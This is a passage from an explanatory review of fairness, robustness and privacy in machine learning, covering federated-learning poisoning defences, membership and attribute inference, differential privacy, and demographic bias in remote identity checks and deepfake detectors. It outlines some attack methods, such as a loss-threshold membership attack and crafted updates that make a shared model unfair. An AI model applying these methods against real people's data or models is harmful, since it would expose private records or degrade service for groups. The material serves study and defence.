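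*The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2021) reports a similar effect for a defence against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model. The defence made the attack much less successful but the model less fair, and the effect grew as participants' data differed more. The tests used pictures of clothes and everyday objects, so they provide little direct evidence about people.

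Part of the difficulty is that a poorly served group and an attacker can look the same to the server. Zhang, Mares De La Cruz and Wang (2025) make the conflict explicit in *FedTilt*, which builds on a "tilted" loss with an adjustable setting t:

(1/t) × log( average of e^(t × loss) )

Training gives more weight to the largest losses when t is positive, which helps whoever the model serves worst, and less weight to them when t is negative, which protects against corrupted data. Suppose three participants have a loss of 1 and the fourth has a loss of 5. The fourth gets 95% of the weight in training if t is 1, 25% if t is close to 0, and 0.6% if t is −1. The right choice depends on whether the fourth participant is poorly served or has corrupted data, and the loss alone doesn't show which.

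### Attacks that make a model unfair

An attacker may want the model to stay accurate but treat one group badly. For example, a company could make a shared model fail on a competitor's products. Chan and Tong (2025) show in *Adversarial Bias* that adding a small share of crafted records to ordinary training data can make a classifier very unfair with little loss of accuracy.

In shared training, the attacker can tamper with the update directly. Rance and Svoboda (2025) describe one method in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* The attacker trains the unfair model it wants, predicts roughly what the other participants will send, and submits an update that cancels theirs and moves the shared model to its target. In a test with census records, the attack aimed to reduce accuracy for women. Overall accuracy fell only from 84.8% to 81.6%, while the paper's measure of disparity rose by 53.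 With Krum it fell by 2, and with the trimmed mean it rose by 2. (Adding noise to updates, a weak form of differential privacy, did little to stop the attack in two of the three tasks.)

Robust rules can therefore protect fairness as well as threaten it. But the participants in this test had similar data, which makes a malicious update easy to spot. Rance and Svoboda argue that when the data is more varied, a robust rule may itself make the model unfair, but leaving it out exposes the model to attack.

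Other attacks are harder to detect. According to *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026), the attack in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (Kasyap, Fang and colleagues, 2025) increased the disparity between groups by up to 90% with a single malicious participant. Trivedi and colleagues point out that the usual rules compare distances between updates and don't measure how a model treats each group, so an unfair update of ordinary size can pass. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report that existing robust defences also fail against an attack designed to damage both accuracy and fairness.

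### Fairis

The defence that Trivedi and colleagues propose, also called Fairis, weights participants by fairness. Each participant measures how much its model's true-positive rate differs between two groups, such as how often it approves creditworthy men and creditworthy women. This gap, F, runs from 0 to 1. The server limits the size of every update, then gives participant k the weight

ωₖ = (η − Fₖ) / Σⱼ (η − Fⱼ)

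where η is a setting slightly above 1. A participant's weight falls as its gap grows but never reaches zero, so no one is excluded completely.

In the paper's example, η is 1.01 and three participants have gaps of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.18. Subtracting each gap from 1.01 gives 0.16, 0.79 and 0.83, which add up to 1.78. Dividing each result by this total gives weights of 9%, 44% and 47%, compared with 33% each in a plain average.

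In a test with Taiwanese credit card records, one of three participants carried out an attack that lowered accuracy by only about half a point, too little to notice. Fairis cut the attacker's weight from 33% to 20%. A stronger attack lowered accuracy by 4 points, and Fairis cut the attacker's weight to 15%. These figures are averages of only three runs.

Fairis fails if the honest participants are already unfair. In the Adult Income census data, the attacker's gap was smaller than the honest average in all but the strongest attack, so Fairis gave the attacker slightly more than a third of the weight. If, for example, the attacker's gap were 0.5 and the others' gaps were 0.6 and 0.7, the attacker would get 41%. FairFed, an earlier method, avoids this by comparing each participant with the average, but an attacker can exploit that by staying close to the average.

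Fairis also depends on participants reporting their gaps honestly. If the first participant in the paper's example reported a gap of 0 instead of 0.85, its weight would rise from 9% to 38%. A digital signature wouldn't prevent this, because it only verifies who sent the number.

Even honestly reported gaps can be misleading. Suppose one bank has 99 qualified male applicants and 1 qualified female applicant and approves them all, while another has 1 man and 99 women, all qualified, and rejects them all. Each bank reports a gap of zero, yet together they approve 99% of the men and 1% of the women. Small participants can also report a gap by chance when they treat both groups equally. If a bank gives every qualified applicant an 80% chance of approval but has only ten from each group, it will report a gap of about 0.14 on average, and its updates will count for less.

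Reducing an attacker's influence doesn't guarantee fairer results. In the Taiwanese data, the honest participants' models were about as unfair under Fairis as under the other methods.

### Bucketing, personal models and server checks

Newer rules try to tolerate differences between honest participants. *BOBA* (2022) is meant for participants whose data have different mixes of labels. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the weight given to each participant's update during training. In bucketing, a simpler method, the server sorts participants into random groups, averages each group's updates and applies a robust rule to those averages. The averaging makes an unusual hospital's update stand out less.

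Bucketing needs more than 2f buckets, where f is the number of attackers. Four hospitals in pairs make only two buckets, and the median of two numbers is their average. In the earlier example, pairing A with D and B with C gives 2.0 and 1.15, whose median is 1.575, the same as the plain average of all four hospitals. If D sent 300, the result would be 75.8, so bucketing would remove the median's protection. Six hospitals in pairs make three buckets, enough for one attacker but not for two.

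Another remedy is to let each participant keep a personal model. In a method called Ditto, participant k trains a model v that minimises

(loss on its own data) + (μ/2) × ‖v − shared model‖²

If μ is 0, the participant trains alone, and if μ is very large, it ends up with the shared model. Suppose the best value for hospital D's own data is 3.0, its loss is half the squared distance from that value, and the shared model's value is 1.15. With μ at 1, D's personal model settles at about 2.08, so D recovers much of what it lost through the use of the median.

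Personal models help most when a participant has enough data to train on, and a hospital with 30 patients may not. *FedTilt* also reports that Ditto doesn't withstand corrupted data that enters in every round. Salazar and colleagues describe a study of hospital records in which personal models tended to improve fairness in hospitals with serious bias but could worsen it in those with less. Because a personal model adapts to a hospital rather than to a demographic group, it does little for people who are a small minority in every hospital.

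The server can also judge updates by their effects. In *FedVal*, Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023) score each participant's update on validation data that the server holds, checking both accuracy and fairness between groups. An unusual update that helps a neglected group can then keep its weight, and participants don't have to report their own fairness. But the server needs enough records from that group to measure the effect, and hospitals often choose shared training because they can't hand over such records.

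## Privacy defences and small groups in the training data

Shared training keeps records inside each hospital, but an attacker may still be able to tell from the finished model whose records it was trained on. This risk is often higher for people from small or unusual groups. The main defence, differential privacy, lowers the risk but can reduce accuracy far more for some groups than for others.

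### Membership inference with a loss threshold

Models are usually a little more confident about records they trained on than about new ones, and membership inference exploits this. A simple version uses the loss, which is −ln p when the model gives probability p to the correct answer:

1. The attacker starts with a person's record and the correct answer, such as a diagnosis.
2. The attacker submits the record and notes the probability p that the model gives to that answer.
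3. The attacker calculates the loss. It is 0.05 if p is 95% and 0.51 if p is 60%.
4. If the loss is below a threshold, say 0.2, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data.

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a person's record and learns only that it was in the training data. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts from blood tests how well cancer immunotherapy will work. Knowing that a person was in that model's training data is enough to reveal that they have cancer.

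### Why small groups and unusual records stand out

Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, show that adding one person's record changes the model's output for that record by an amount roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the size of that person's group. The derivation assumes that the model learns about each group mainly from that group's own records.

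Suppose a model predicts recovery time by averaging the training patients in the same group, and one patient took 10 days longer than the others' average. If the group has nine other patients, adding this one to the training data raises the prediction by a day and cuts the patient's loss (here the squared error) from 100 to 81. If it has 999 others, the loss only falls to 99.8. The loss also falls much less for a less unusual patient. In the group of ten, the loss for a patient one day above the others' average would fall from 1 to 0.81.

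A single loss threshold would miss the first patient, whose loss is high whether or not the model was trained on their record. Likelihood-ratio attacks avoid this problem by comparing the model's confidence in a record with that of reference models, ideally some trained on the record and some not.

### Vulnerability disparity

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy for All*, define vulnerability disparity as

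VD = TPR(B) − TPR(A)

where TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of a group's training records that the attack correctly identifies. In this invented example, group B is the smaller one:

| Group | Training records flagged | Other records flagged | TPR | Attack accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 600 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 60% | 55% |
| B | 75 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 75% | 70% |

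The vulnerability disparity is 15 percentage points, but this measure does not count false alarms. If the attack had also flagged 75 of B's 100 records outside the training data, the disparity would still be 15 points, even though the attack would be no better than guessing for B. Suleymanov and colleagues therefore use attack accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the training records the attack classifies correctly and the other records it classifies correctly. They report the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy.

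Zhang and colleagues found disparities by race and sex in four datasets, including hospital and criminal justice records. They deliberately let their models overfit, which makes membership inference easier, so the size of those disparities is weak evidence of how large they would be in carefully trained models.

### Patients whom the average hides

Knolle and colleagues, who tried harder to avoid overfitting, audited models trained on seven clinical datasets, including X-rays, heart traces and emergency records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients and measured how well an attacker could tell which models had been trained on a given record. On average, attacks were often close to guessing, but they were nearly perfect against a few patients. In the skin-image data, the share of patients facing near-perfect attacks rose from none with the smallest model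 to about one in ten with a much larger one.

They then looked at which groups made up the riskiest 1% of records. In the emergency data, records of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were 2.3 times as common there as in the dataset overall, and records of Black patients were 1.3 times as common. Even so, only about 2.3% of Medicaid patients' records were in the riskiest 1%.

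A patient's exposure may depend more on being unusual than on demographic traits. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained small classifiers on the outputs of existing chest X-ray models. How strongly those outputs reflected a patient's age, sex or race did not predict how exposed the patient was. In one dataset, all 72 associations they tested were practically zero. Patients with many findings or few similar neighbours were easier to detect, although most of the variation remained unexplained.

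The classifier's design made a much larger difference. With one X-ray model, the attack's AUC was 0.91 against a small neural network and 0.69 against a simple linear classifier that was just as good at diagnosis. Training the network for 5 passes instead of 30 also lowered the AUC to 0.69. Both changes are easy ways to reduce everyone's exposure without adding noise. But *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) reports that different attacks identify different records, so an audit that uses only one attack can miss people.

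### Training with differential privacy

Formally, differential privacy requires that, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible models,

Pr[ training on D gives a model in S ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[ training on D′ gives a model in S ] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The usual method, DP-SGD, changes ordinary training as follows:

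1. Pick a random batch of examples and calculate each one's gradient, the direction and size of the change it would make to the model.
2. Clip any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise in proportion to C.
4. Update the model with the noisy total.
5. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the budget ε.

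If half of the candidate records were in the training data and δ is negligible, the guarantee caps an attacker's accuracy at e^ε / (1 + e^ε). The cap is 52% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 99.97% for ε = 8, a value that Suleymanov and colleagues used for neural networks. In practice, attacks on models trained at ε = 8 are much less accurate than the cap, but the guarantee still allows large differences in their accuracy between groups.

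A per-record privacy guarantee also gives weaker protection to people with many records. If the guarantee limits privacy loss to ε = 1 for each record, the limit for a patient with five records can be as high as 5. Knolle and colleagues found that, at ε = 1, some patients' exposure exceeded the limit for a single record.

Knolle says in Physics World (2026) that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted such tools, so most patients don't have even this protection.

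### One guarantee, unequal leakage

DP-SGD's privacy guarantee is calculated as if every example's gradient always had the maximum length C. Many gradients are much shorter, which makes them harder to detect under the noise. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yu, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) therefore calculates a separate ε for each example from its gradients in the actual training run.

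Take a simplified case where every example takes part in every step. If an example's clipped gradient has length g in each of T steps, and the noise has standard deviation s, then

ρ = T g² / (2s²) and individual ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

With C = 1, T = 100, s = 20 and δ = 0.00001, the results are:

| Gradient length in each step | ρ | Individual ε |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 (the maximum) | 0.125 | 2.52 |
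| 0.5 | 0.031 | 1.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.24 |

The developer can truthfully promise everyone an ε of 2.52, but people whose records are easy for the model get about ten times more protection than people whose records are hard for it, who get only the promised level.

Yu and colleagues found that most examples in their tests had stronger protection than guaranteed, and that examples with a higher loss had weaker protection. When they trained a model to identify sex in UTKFace photographs, the average ε was 35% higher for the racial group with the lowest accuracy than for the one with the highest. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding difference between classes was 44%. The people the model serves worst therefore tend to get the weakest privacy. However, an individual ε is an upper limit on what an attacker can learn, not a measurement of it.

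Researchers can test whether the difference is real by running attacks. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the attacker's advantage on the most and least exposed groups, using a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for a perfect attack. It also tests a version of DP-SGD that clips a group's gradients more tightly if that group contributes more to the model's updates.

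| Dataset | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, DP-SGD | Gap, group clipping | Accuracy, DP-SGD (%) | Accuracy, group clipping (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | 4.92 | 3.54 | 2.92 | 94.5 | 92.6 |
| UTKFace | 1.75 | 1.19 | 0.74 | 86.8 | 84.6 |
| Law school | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 89.7 | 89.6 |
| Adult Income | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 84.9 | 84.9 |

DP-SGD narrowed the gap in all four datasets but closed it in none. The gaps in data about people were small even without it, and the MNIST groups are digits rather than people. The result also depends on the audit method. When Yang and colleagues used one loss threshold for all MNIST records, DP-SGD seemed to widen the gap slightly, from 2.45 to 2.63. The figures in the table use a separate threshold for each record, which comes closer to the worst case. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2020 that differential privacy changed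 the disparity unpredictably, which may be partly due to such differences in method.

### Who pays in accuracy

Suppose that 90 majority examples each pull one of the model's parameters down by 1, while 10 minority examples each pull it up by 9, so the two groups cancel out. If the clipping limit C is 1, clipping leaves the majority's total pull at 90 but cuts the minority's from 90 to 10, and the parameter moves down, in the majority's direction.

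Noise also affects small groups more than large ones. A noise standard deviation of 20 is small compared with a large group's combined pull of 1,000, but it is twice a small group's pull of 10. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) attributes the unequal harm to clipping, unequal group sizes, and differences in how strong each group's distinguishing features are.

Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed in 2019 that DP-SGD reduces accuracy more for some groups than others. Later studies, which Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) review in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, found the effect even with slight imbalances and loose privacy guarantees. Large groups can also lose more accuracy if their gradients are bigger. In 2023, de Oliveira and others suggested that the problem mostly disappears if developers tune settings such as the learning rate specifically for private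 training. Demelius and colleagues tested this with up to 384 combinations of settings per dataset and found that tuning often gives a better trade-off but doesn't reliably remove the disparity. Tuning also uses some of the privacy budget, because the chosen settings can reveal something about the data.

Suleymanov and colleagues found much larger losses. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they replaced ordinary random forests (collections of decision trees) with differentially private ones. They grouped people by membership in the privileged group and by whether their true outcome was the one labelled favourable.

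| Dataset | Unprivileged, unfavourable | Privileged, unfavourable | Unprivileged, favourable | Privileged, favourable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical expenditure (race) | +2 | +5 | −25 | −33 |
| Bank marketing (age) | +4 | +2 | −40 | −35 |
| COMPAS reoffending (race) | +13 | +14 | −30 | −37 |

The losses depended more on people's outcomes than on their race or age, although the audit presents them as a harm to under-represented groups. People with favourable outcomes lost 25 to 40 points whether or not they were privileged, while everyone else gained slightly. This is probably because the noisy models predicted the unfavourable outcome for far more people. An average fairness score can improve when this happens, through levelling down.

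Clipping gradients less is one way to protect accuracy. Some versions of DP-SGD adjust the clipping threshold C during training, and *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) sets a minimum for it, which preserves more of the minority's gradients and improves accuracy for the worst-served class. Yang and colleagues instead clip high-contributing groups more, which narrows the leakage gap. They report that this didn't worsen differences in accuracy, but developers may still have to choose between equal accuracy and equal privacy.

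### Whether fairness methods raise or lower the risk

In the same July 2026 audit, Suleymanov and colleagues also tested five common fairness methods on ten versions of six public datasets and one artificial dataset, covering lending, bank marketing, law school, medical spending and criminal justice. They used three membership attacks: a likelihood-ratio attack adapted to each subgroup and two that choose loss thresholds.

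| Method | What it changes | Effect on membership risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic records | Adds or removes records to balance outcomes | Lower on some datasets, higher for some subgroups with neural networks |
| Feature repair | Weakens the link between features and the protected trait | Sometimes higher, sometimes lower |
| Reweighting | Gives some training records more weight | Usually slightly lower |
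| Fairness constraint | Limits differences between groups during training | Much lower for random forests, poor results for simpler models |
| Output adjustment | Alters the finished model's predictions | Close to guessing, but with unpredictable losses of accuracy |

Overall accuracy usually changed by no more than 3 points, but accuracy for individual subgroups changed by up to 33. The smallest subgroups generally remained the most exposed under every method. A subgroup counts as small if it has few examples in the training data, so small subgroups can include socially privileged people. In the COMPAS data, one under-represented subgroup was white defendants with a favourable outcome.

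Reweighting can make minority records easier or harder to detect in the training data. Suppose a model predicts a single average for 90 majority and 10 minority patients, so each patient contributes 1% of it. If the developer gives each minority patient nine times the weight, so that both groups count equally, each minority patient contributes 5% and becomes easier to detect. But if the model already calculates a separate average for the minority, multiplying all their weights by nine changes nothing. Reweighting can also improve the model's fit for the minority as a whole, including people outside the training data, which makes the minority's training records stand out less.

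Earlier work by Chang and Shokri, from 2021, was more pessimistic, finding that fairness-aware training can widen differences in privacy risk. The two results are compatible, since the earlier work tested fewer methods and kinds of model, and fairness constraints on decision trees also did poorly in the new audit. Askari and Golnari removed most of the age, sex and race information that a linear model could extract from the X-ray data. With one X-ray model, this cut the gap in missed disease between patients under 40 and the largest age group from 17 points to 5, but barely changed the attack's AUC, which went from 0.698 to 0.700.

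The evidence doesn't support a general rule that fairness methods either weaken or protect minorities' privacy, so developers need to measure the risk for the particular method and model they use. Differential privacy lowered the risk more reliably than any of the fairness methods, but it also reduced accuracy, as described above.

### Inferring a private trait

In an attribute inference attack, the attacker uses a model's predictions and the known traits of a person in the training data to infer an unknown trait, such as marital status. On average these attacks are weak, and often worse than estimating the missing trait from a small outside dataset. Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, found that a few groups can be highly exposed even when the attack is weak on average, and that an attacker who can only query the model can identify those groups.

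On the Adult Income data, an attack that was right 70% of the time overall was right 82% of the time on the most exposed tenth of records, and 87% when it selected that tenth using several traits. On newer census data, accuracy rose from 63% overall to 73% for the most exposed twentieth. The Adult result is better evidence of what happens in practice, because the researchers deliberately gave each US state a different level of vulnerability in the newer test.

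The groups most at risk are those in which the private trait correlates strongly with the outcome the model predicts. If nearly all high earners in one occupation are married, a model trained to predict income will reveal more about marital status in that occupation than in others. Some of what it reveals reflects a pattern in the population, not a leak from the training data. An attacker with outside data that closely matched the Adult records also reached 82% on a targeted tenth without using the model, though not 87%.

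Kabir and colleagues propose a defence called balanced correlation. The developer measures the correlation in each group, finds the group where it is weakest, and leaves out records from the other groups until their correlations match it. On the census data, the defence cut the difference in attack success between men and women from 12.5 points to 2.1, with almost no change in accuracy. A standard fairness constraint reduced it only to 11.5. Across the 51 groups (the states and Washington, D.C.), balanced correlation cut the difference from 23 points to 11.

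The defence used only two-thirds of the original training data in the test on men and women, which would be a serious loss for a group that is already small. The developer also has to know in advance which trait to protect and which groups to compare. Differential privacy does not require this knowledge, but it only hides the effect of individual records, so a pattern that thousands of people share can remain in the model.

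## Detectors of forged faces and voices

An attacker with enough information about someone can try to impersonate them. Banks and governments defend against this with remote identity checks, in which an applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie. If a check works better for some people than for others, some are easier to impersonate, and others are locked out of a bank account or a benefit.

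### The steps of a remote identity check

A full check has four steps, although products combine them differently and some treat deepfake detection as part of liveness detection.

| Step | What the software checks | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document check | Whether the identity card is genuine | A forger opens an account in someone else's name | The holder of a worn or unusual card can't apply |
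| Liveness detection | Whether a live person is present, not a printout, screen or mask | A thief passes by holding up the victim's photograph | Someone in poor light, or who can't follow the instructions, can't get in |
| Face match | Whether the selfie matches the photograph on the card | A thief who looks like the victim uses a stolen card | An owner whose appearance has changed can't use their own card |
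| Deepfake detection | Whether software generated or altered the image | A thief passes with a synthetic video of the victim | An honest applicant becomes a fraud suspect |

An honest applicant has to pass every step, so false alarms add up. If each of four steps wrongly stops 2% of honest applicants in group A and 4% in group B, independently of the other steps, the whole check rejects 1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8% of those in A and 1 − 0.96⁴ = 15.1% of those in B. The gap between the groups grows from 2 percentage points at each step to about 7 overall.

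An impostor with a forged card also has to pass all four steps, so the miss rates multiply. If each step misses 5% of attacks on A and 10% of attacks on B, one attack in 160,000 succeeds against A and one in 10,000 against B, so attacks on B succeed 16 times as often.

In practice the steps aren't independent. A poor camera spoils both the card photograph and the selfie, so the same people tend to fail several steps and the total number locked out is lower than this calculation gives. A very good forgery may fool both the liveness and deepfake detectors, in which case having both adds little protection.

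Retries also change how often users fail and attackers succeed. If attempts are independent, allowing three cuts a 10% failure rate to 0.1% and a 20% failure rate to 0.8%. Retries don't help someone whose phone causes the same failure every time, and they raise an attacker's chance of success from, say, 2% to nearly 6%.

### The General Services Administration study

The best evidence on commercial products comes from a study by the US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government login site Login.gov. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports how often five products rejected genuine applicants. Between August 2023 and April 2024, 3,991 people used their own phones to photograph their identity cards and themselves, once for each product. The researchers gave the products animal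 names to keep the vendors anonymous.

| Product | Genuine applicants rejected (%) | Range counted as equitable (%) | Groups outside the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marmot | 10.5 | 6.0–15.0 | None |
| Badger | 14.3 | 6.4–22.2 | None |
| Wombat | 14.6 | 9.7–19.5 | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants (rejected less) |
| Dingo | 15.8 | 10.3–21.3 | Black participants and people with the darkest skin (rejected more) |
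| Hedgehog | 53.1 | 44.9–61.3 | None |

Fatima and colleagues set each range by resampling the participants 1,000 times and recording the largest change in any group's rejection rate. This allows for the number of groups compared, but it makes the test so lenient that Badger could have rejected 22% of one group and still counted as equitable. Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog also rejected the 576 people with the darkest skin at rates close to the upper limit, so Dingo may not be the only product that rejects this group more often.

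Even the best product rejected more than one in ten genuine applicants, as would happen with four independent steps that each had a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. The published results don't show which step caused the rejections. GSA planned to analyse each step and publish full results in 2025, according to its *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants*.

The products are commercial, but nobody's benefits depended on the result. Participants didn't know whether they had passed, so they had no reason to try again as a real applicant would, which may have inflated the rejection rates. On the other hand, the analysis left out people who gave up partway, who may have struggled more. The results also exclude fraud, so they show who gets locked out but not who is easier to impersonate.

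### Liveness detection and face matching

The US Department of Homeland Security tests the steps separately, using commercial products and paid volunteers. Active liveness products require the user to do something, such as turn their head, while passive ones need only an ordinary selfie. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that active products wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. The median passive product rejected nobody.

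Passive products therefore seem fairer to older people, but they may let more attacks through. In the department's 2025 tests, only one of 12 passive products met the minimum standard for catching attacks, compared with three of six active ones, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Idemia, a vendor, claims that its product caught every attack in each sex, race and skin-tone group in the earlier tests, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*.

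In the 2025 tests, the median face-matching product wrongly accepted impostors 11 times as often when they were demographically similar to the victim, and only seven of 16 products kept such errors acceptably low. A thief can choose to steal the card of someone demographically similar, so error rates for random impostors understate the risk. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* also reports that a couple of products failed more often for some groups when extracting the photograph from the identity card.

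*Identity Check Bias Evaluation* (2024), by the testing company BixeLab, describes a test of the New Zealand government's Identity Check on 148 staff of the department that runs it. The liveness detector rejected 21 of 162 attempts, mostly because of blur, lighting or pose, but everyone passed within three tries. BixeLab found no significant difference between Māori and other participants. However, only about 41 Māori took part, so even if 7% of Māori users could not pass, there would be a 5% chance of no failures among them. None of the participants had tā moko, the traditional Māori tattoos often worn on the face.

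The same test compared selfies with other people's passport photographs. The system wrongly accepted 0.09% of these pairs, and a higher proportion among Māori and Pacific Islanders. The department's staff attributed the difference partly to poor images. BixeLab judged the service fair in terms of usability, meaning who gets locked out, but the higher false-match rate makes people in these groups easier to impersonate. Tests that compare groups often emphasize usability. A liveness test that BixeLab ran with the company ID R&D also focused on false alarms instead of missed attacks, as Biometric Update's *Bias testing introduced for biometric liveness detection in ID R&D BixeLab collaboration* reports.

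Laboratory studies can measure both missed attacks and wrongful rejections. Ntung, Tuyisenge and Ndibwile (2026), in *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection*, trained liveness detectors on African and East Asian faces and tested them on those two groups and on Central Asian faces. Their best model missed at most 0.6% of attacks in any group. It wrongly rejected 0.7% of genuine African images, 0.5% of East Asian ones and 2.9% of Central Asian ones. An older type of network rejected 10.4% of the genuine Central Asian images.

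The paper also reports an 83% smaller gap between African and East Asian faces than in earlier work, but this figure means little because it compares a gap in average error with a gap in accuracy. The researchers adjusted contrast and brightness more strongly for African faces, using ethnicity labels that a commercial product would not normally have.

### Deepfake detectors

Evidence on deepfake detectors comes from laboratory tests of research models, not products in use. Trinh and Liu reported large differences between groups in 2021. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (Brown and Russell, 2026) cites a detector that wrongly flagged 14.0% of genuine images of women and 7.7% of those of men. Detection rates were also 5 to 11 percentage points lower for fakes of African people, especially men. *FairReL* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Xception, a standard detector,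 flagged real faces of Black women more than three times as often as those of white men.

Unbalanced training data is one likely cause. Joshi (2025), in *Age-Diverse Deepfake Dataset*, used software to estimate the ages of people in Celeb-DF and FaceForensics++, two video collections used to train many detectors. Of 1,575 real videos, only five showed people over 50, and none showed anyone under 19.

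A larger collection, AI-Face, has more than a million images with labels for sex, skin tone and estimated age. *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare the paper's own detector, IIL, with ten others. The table shows four of the eleven, including PG-FDD, an earlier detector designed to be fair. Each figure is the gap between groups, in percentage points, in either the share of fakes caught or the share of real faces flagged as fake, whichever gap is larger.

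| Groups compared | Xception | EfficientNet-B4 | PG-FDD | IIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three skin tones | 8.8 | 8.3 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| Women and men | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Five age groups | 27.9 | 6.8 | 14.8 | 1.1 |
| Six combinations of sex and skin tone | 10.5 | 17.6 | 9.6 | 1.5 |

All four detectors have an AUC above 0.98, so reporting only the overall AUC, as is usual, would hide these differences. Age produced the largest gaps for most detectors, although research on bias has concentrated on race and sex. Combinations also matter, since EfficientNet-B4's gap across the six combined groups is twice its gap by skin tone and three times its gap by sex.

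### Retraining with invariant learning

IIL aims to stop a detector from relying on clues, such as skin texture, that are informative for one group and misleading for another. Training works like this:

1. Draw images so that all six combinations of sex and skin tone appear equally often. (The largest group has 105 times as many images as the smallest.)
2. Train the detector for one pass through the data, with penalties for differences between groups.
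3. For each later batch, hold the detector fixed and sort the six groups into partitions in a way that makes the detector's losses as unequal as possible.
4. Update the detector to reduce its errors, the differences between groups and an "invariance" penalty.

For partitions k with loss Lₖ, the invariance penalty is

Σ ( slope of Lₖ when all the detector's scores are multiplied by w, measured at w = 1 )²

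Suppose the detector treats smooth skin as a sign of forgery, and this is reliable in one partition but not in another. Multiplying the scores by slightly more than 1 would reduce the loss in the first partition and increase it in the other. Both the decrease and the increase add to the penalty, which is zero only when the same scaling is best for every partition. The penalty therefore favours clues that work for everyone.

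In a smaller experiment, Ezeakunne and colleagues left out the invariance penalty but kept the penalties for group differences. The detector then classified every image as fake, so all groups had the same false-positive rate of 100%, an extreme case of levelling down. The full method avoided this. In the main test, it flagged fewer than 2.5% of real faces as fake, less than a quarter of PG-FDD's rate.

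### Correcting a detector without retraining

An organisation that buys a detector usually can't retrain it. Brown and Russell's Face-Feature Tuning instead corrects the detector's output. A standard face recognition network turns each face into 512 numbers that describe its appearance. A small additional network computes a new score from those numbers and the detector's score. It learns from images labelled real or fake and needs no labels for race, sex or age.

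For faces that look alike, the correction is roughly

new score = a × old score + b

where a and b depend on the face's appearance. Suppose the detector gives a genuine photograph a score of 0.5, equivalent to a 62% probability of being fake. If the detector tends to be too suspicious of similar faces, the correction might use a = 1 and b = −1. The new score is −0.5, or 38%, and the photograph passes.

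On OpenForensics, a public set of forged faces, the method reduced Xception's calibration error by 65% for women and 76% for men. Among the methods compared, it also had the highest accuracy for the worst-served of 14 groups. As with text filters, recalibration can't help if the detector gives real and fake faces of a certain kind nearly the same scores. The small network also needs new labelled examples when forgers change their techniques, although refitting it takes much less work than retraining the detector.

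### Unseen forgeries

IIL's main results come from test images in AI-Face, the same collection as its training images. Ezeakunne and colleagues also tested it separately on four datasets, but AI-Face draws on all four, so those tests give little evidence of how well IIL detects new kinds of forgery.

Lu and colleagues did test their detector, FairReL, on datasets it hadn't seen. It raised AUC by 3.9 percentage points over the best earlier fairness method and reduced differences in false-positive rates by 10.2%. If that reduction is relative, about nine-tenths of the disparity remained. On familiar data, IIL's gap was less than a sixth of PG-FDD's. The two papers use different measures, but the contrast is a reason not to expect IIL's gains to carry over in full to unseen data.

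*Fair Talking-Bench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test, with 2,964 real videos and 23,712 fakes from eight recent programs that make a portrait appear to speak. The videos are balanced across 48 subgroups, formed by combining two sexes, six age ranges and four racial groups. Without retraining, 15 of 17 existing detectors had an AUC below 0.72, and the best reached 0.81. A detector with scores this low gives weak protection even if it performs equally well for every group.

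Wu and colleagues also trained four detectors on balanced and unbalanced datasets of the same size. With balanced data, the AUC of one detector, TALL, rose from 0.990 to 0.999, and its largest gap between groups fell from 22.2 to 11.1 points. Balanced data probably helps, but the fairness figures are very noisy because the test set has only about 300 real videos, or six per subgroup. Even if every subgroup had an underlying false-positive rate of 5%, there would be an 80% chance that at least one had two or more false alarms out of six, a measured rate of 33% or higher.

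### Detectors of forged voices

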